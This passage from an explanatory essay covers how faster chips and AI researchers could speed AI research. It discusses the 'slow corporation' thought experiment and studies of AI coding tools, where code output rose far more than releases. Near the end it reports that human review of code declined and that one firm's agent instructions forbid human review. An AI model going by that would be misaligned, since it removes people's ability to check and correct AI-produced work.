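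These estimates all assume that computing power stays fixed while thinking speeds up. If a company replaced all its chips with faster ones, its experiments would speed up along with its AI researchers, so experiments would not hold the researchers back more than they do now. A chip like HC1 would speed up the researchers but not the experiments that require training, because it can run a finished model but can't train a new one.

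AI systems that do research also use chips that their experiments need. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if researchers were slower. They imagine three companies that each have the same total computing power, 10 million H100s running for a year.

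| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think and work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mixture | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's disadvantage is roughly the reverse of AutomatedCorp's advantage. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that if having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar factor. They expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

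They account for each extra worker adding less than the last. The workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, but they treat the two changes as about equally valuable.

The argument fails if research is near a point where more thinking stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of its water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power available to it grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in about 12 years, and neither computing power nor thinking became useless. They also imagine aliens who have the same computers as we do but whose researchers are as slow as SlowCorp's. To the aliens, an ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could use the same reasoning to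 doubt that human speed would help much.

Computing power grew gradually, however, and laboratories had time to adapt. SlowCorp seems hopeless partly because it has a week to do research that people have organised around months-long training runs. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to finish training sooner, so it might not be far behind. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore some of these difficulties, but that is hard when the answer depends on intuition. Their guess of 20 also conflicts with the lower values of σ, because by the formula above, even unlimited labour could produce a 20-fold gain only if σ were above about 0.81.

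### When programmers write code faster

Software companies have recently been through a milder version of this change. The evidence is about the use of AI tools, not faster hardware, so it applies to machine speed only by analogy. But it shows what happens when one stage of a job becomes much faster and the others don't.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

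| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Amdahl's law predicts this result if the work that AI sped up had originally taken about a third of the time needed for a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, much lower than the manufacturing figure. Some of the extra code may also have had little value, and developers may not have wanted to release new versions more often.

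The gains shrink further when they reach users. More new apps appeared in app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the economists examined. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

Anthropic's staff, who both use AI and do AI research, show a similar gap. They merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but engineers in a company survey put their overall productivity gain at about fourfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers even that estimate very likely too high.

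*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company as its bottleneck moved. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, mostly through gains in newer projects. The company placed no limits on use of the tools, so other companies may gain less. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the exact effect uncertain.

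Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to check. Automated review overtook human review within months, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company had to reverse or repair had not risen by April 2026, so the weaker human checks had caused no visible harm by then. Some kinds of damage, such as engineers no longer understanding their own code, might take longer to appear.

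The firm therefore got past its bottleneck by reorganising, as Davidson expects AI researchers to do, although it took months rather than days. Others want to go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review of code, while critics insist that people must stay responsible for what gets merged. The choice affects how much a company can gain from faster chips. A chip that lets AI write code ten times as fast mostly lengthens the review queue if people check every change, but if AI does the reviewing, the chip speeds up both stages until users become the bottleneck.
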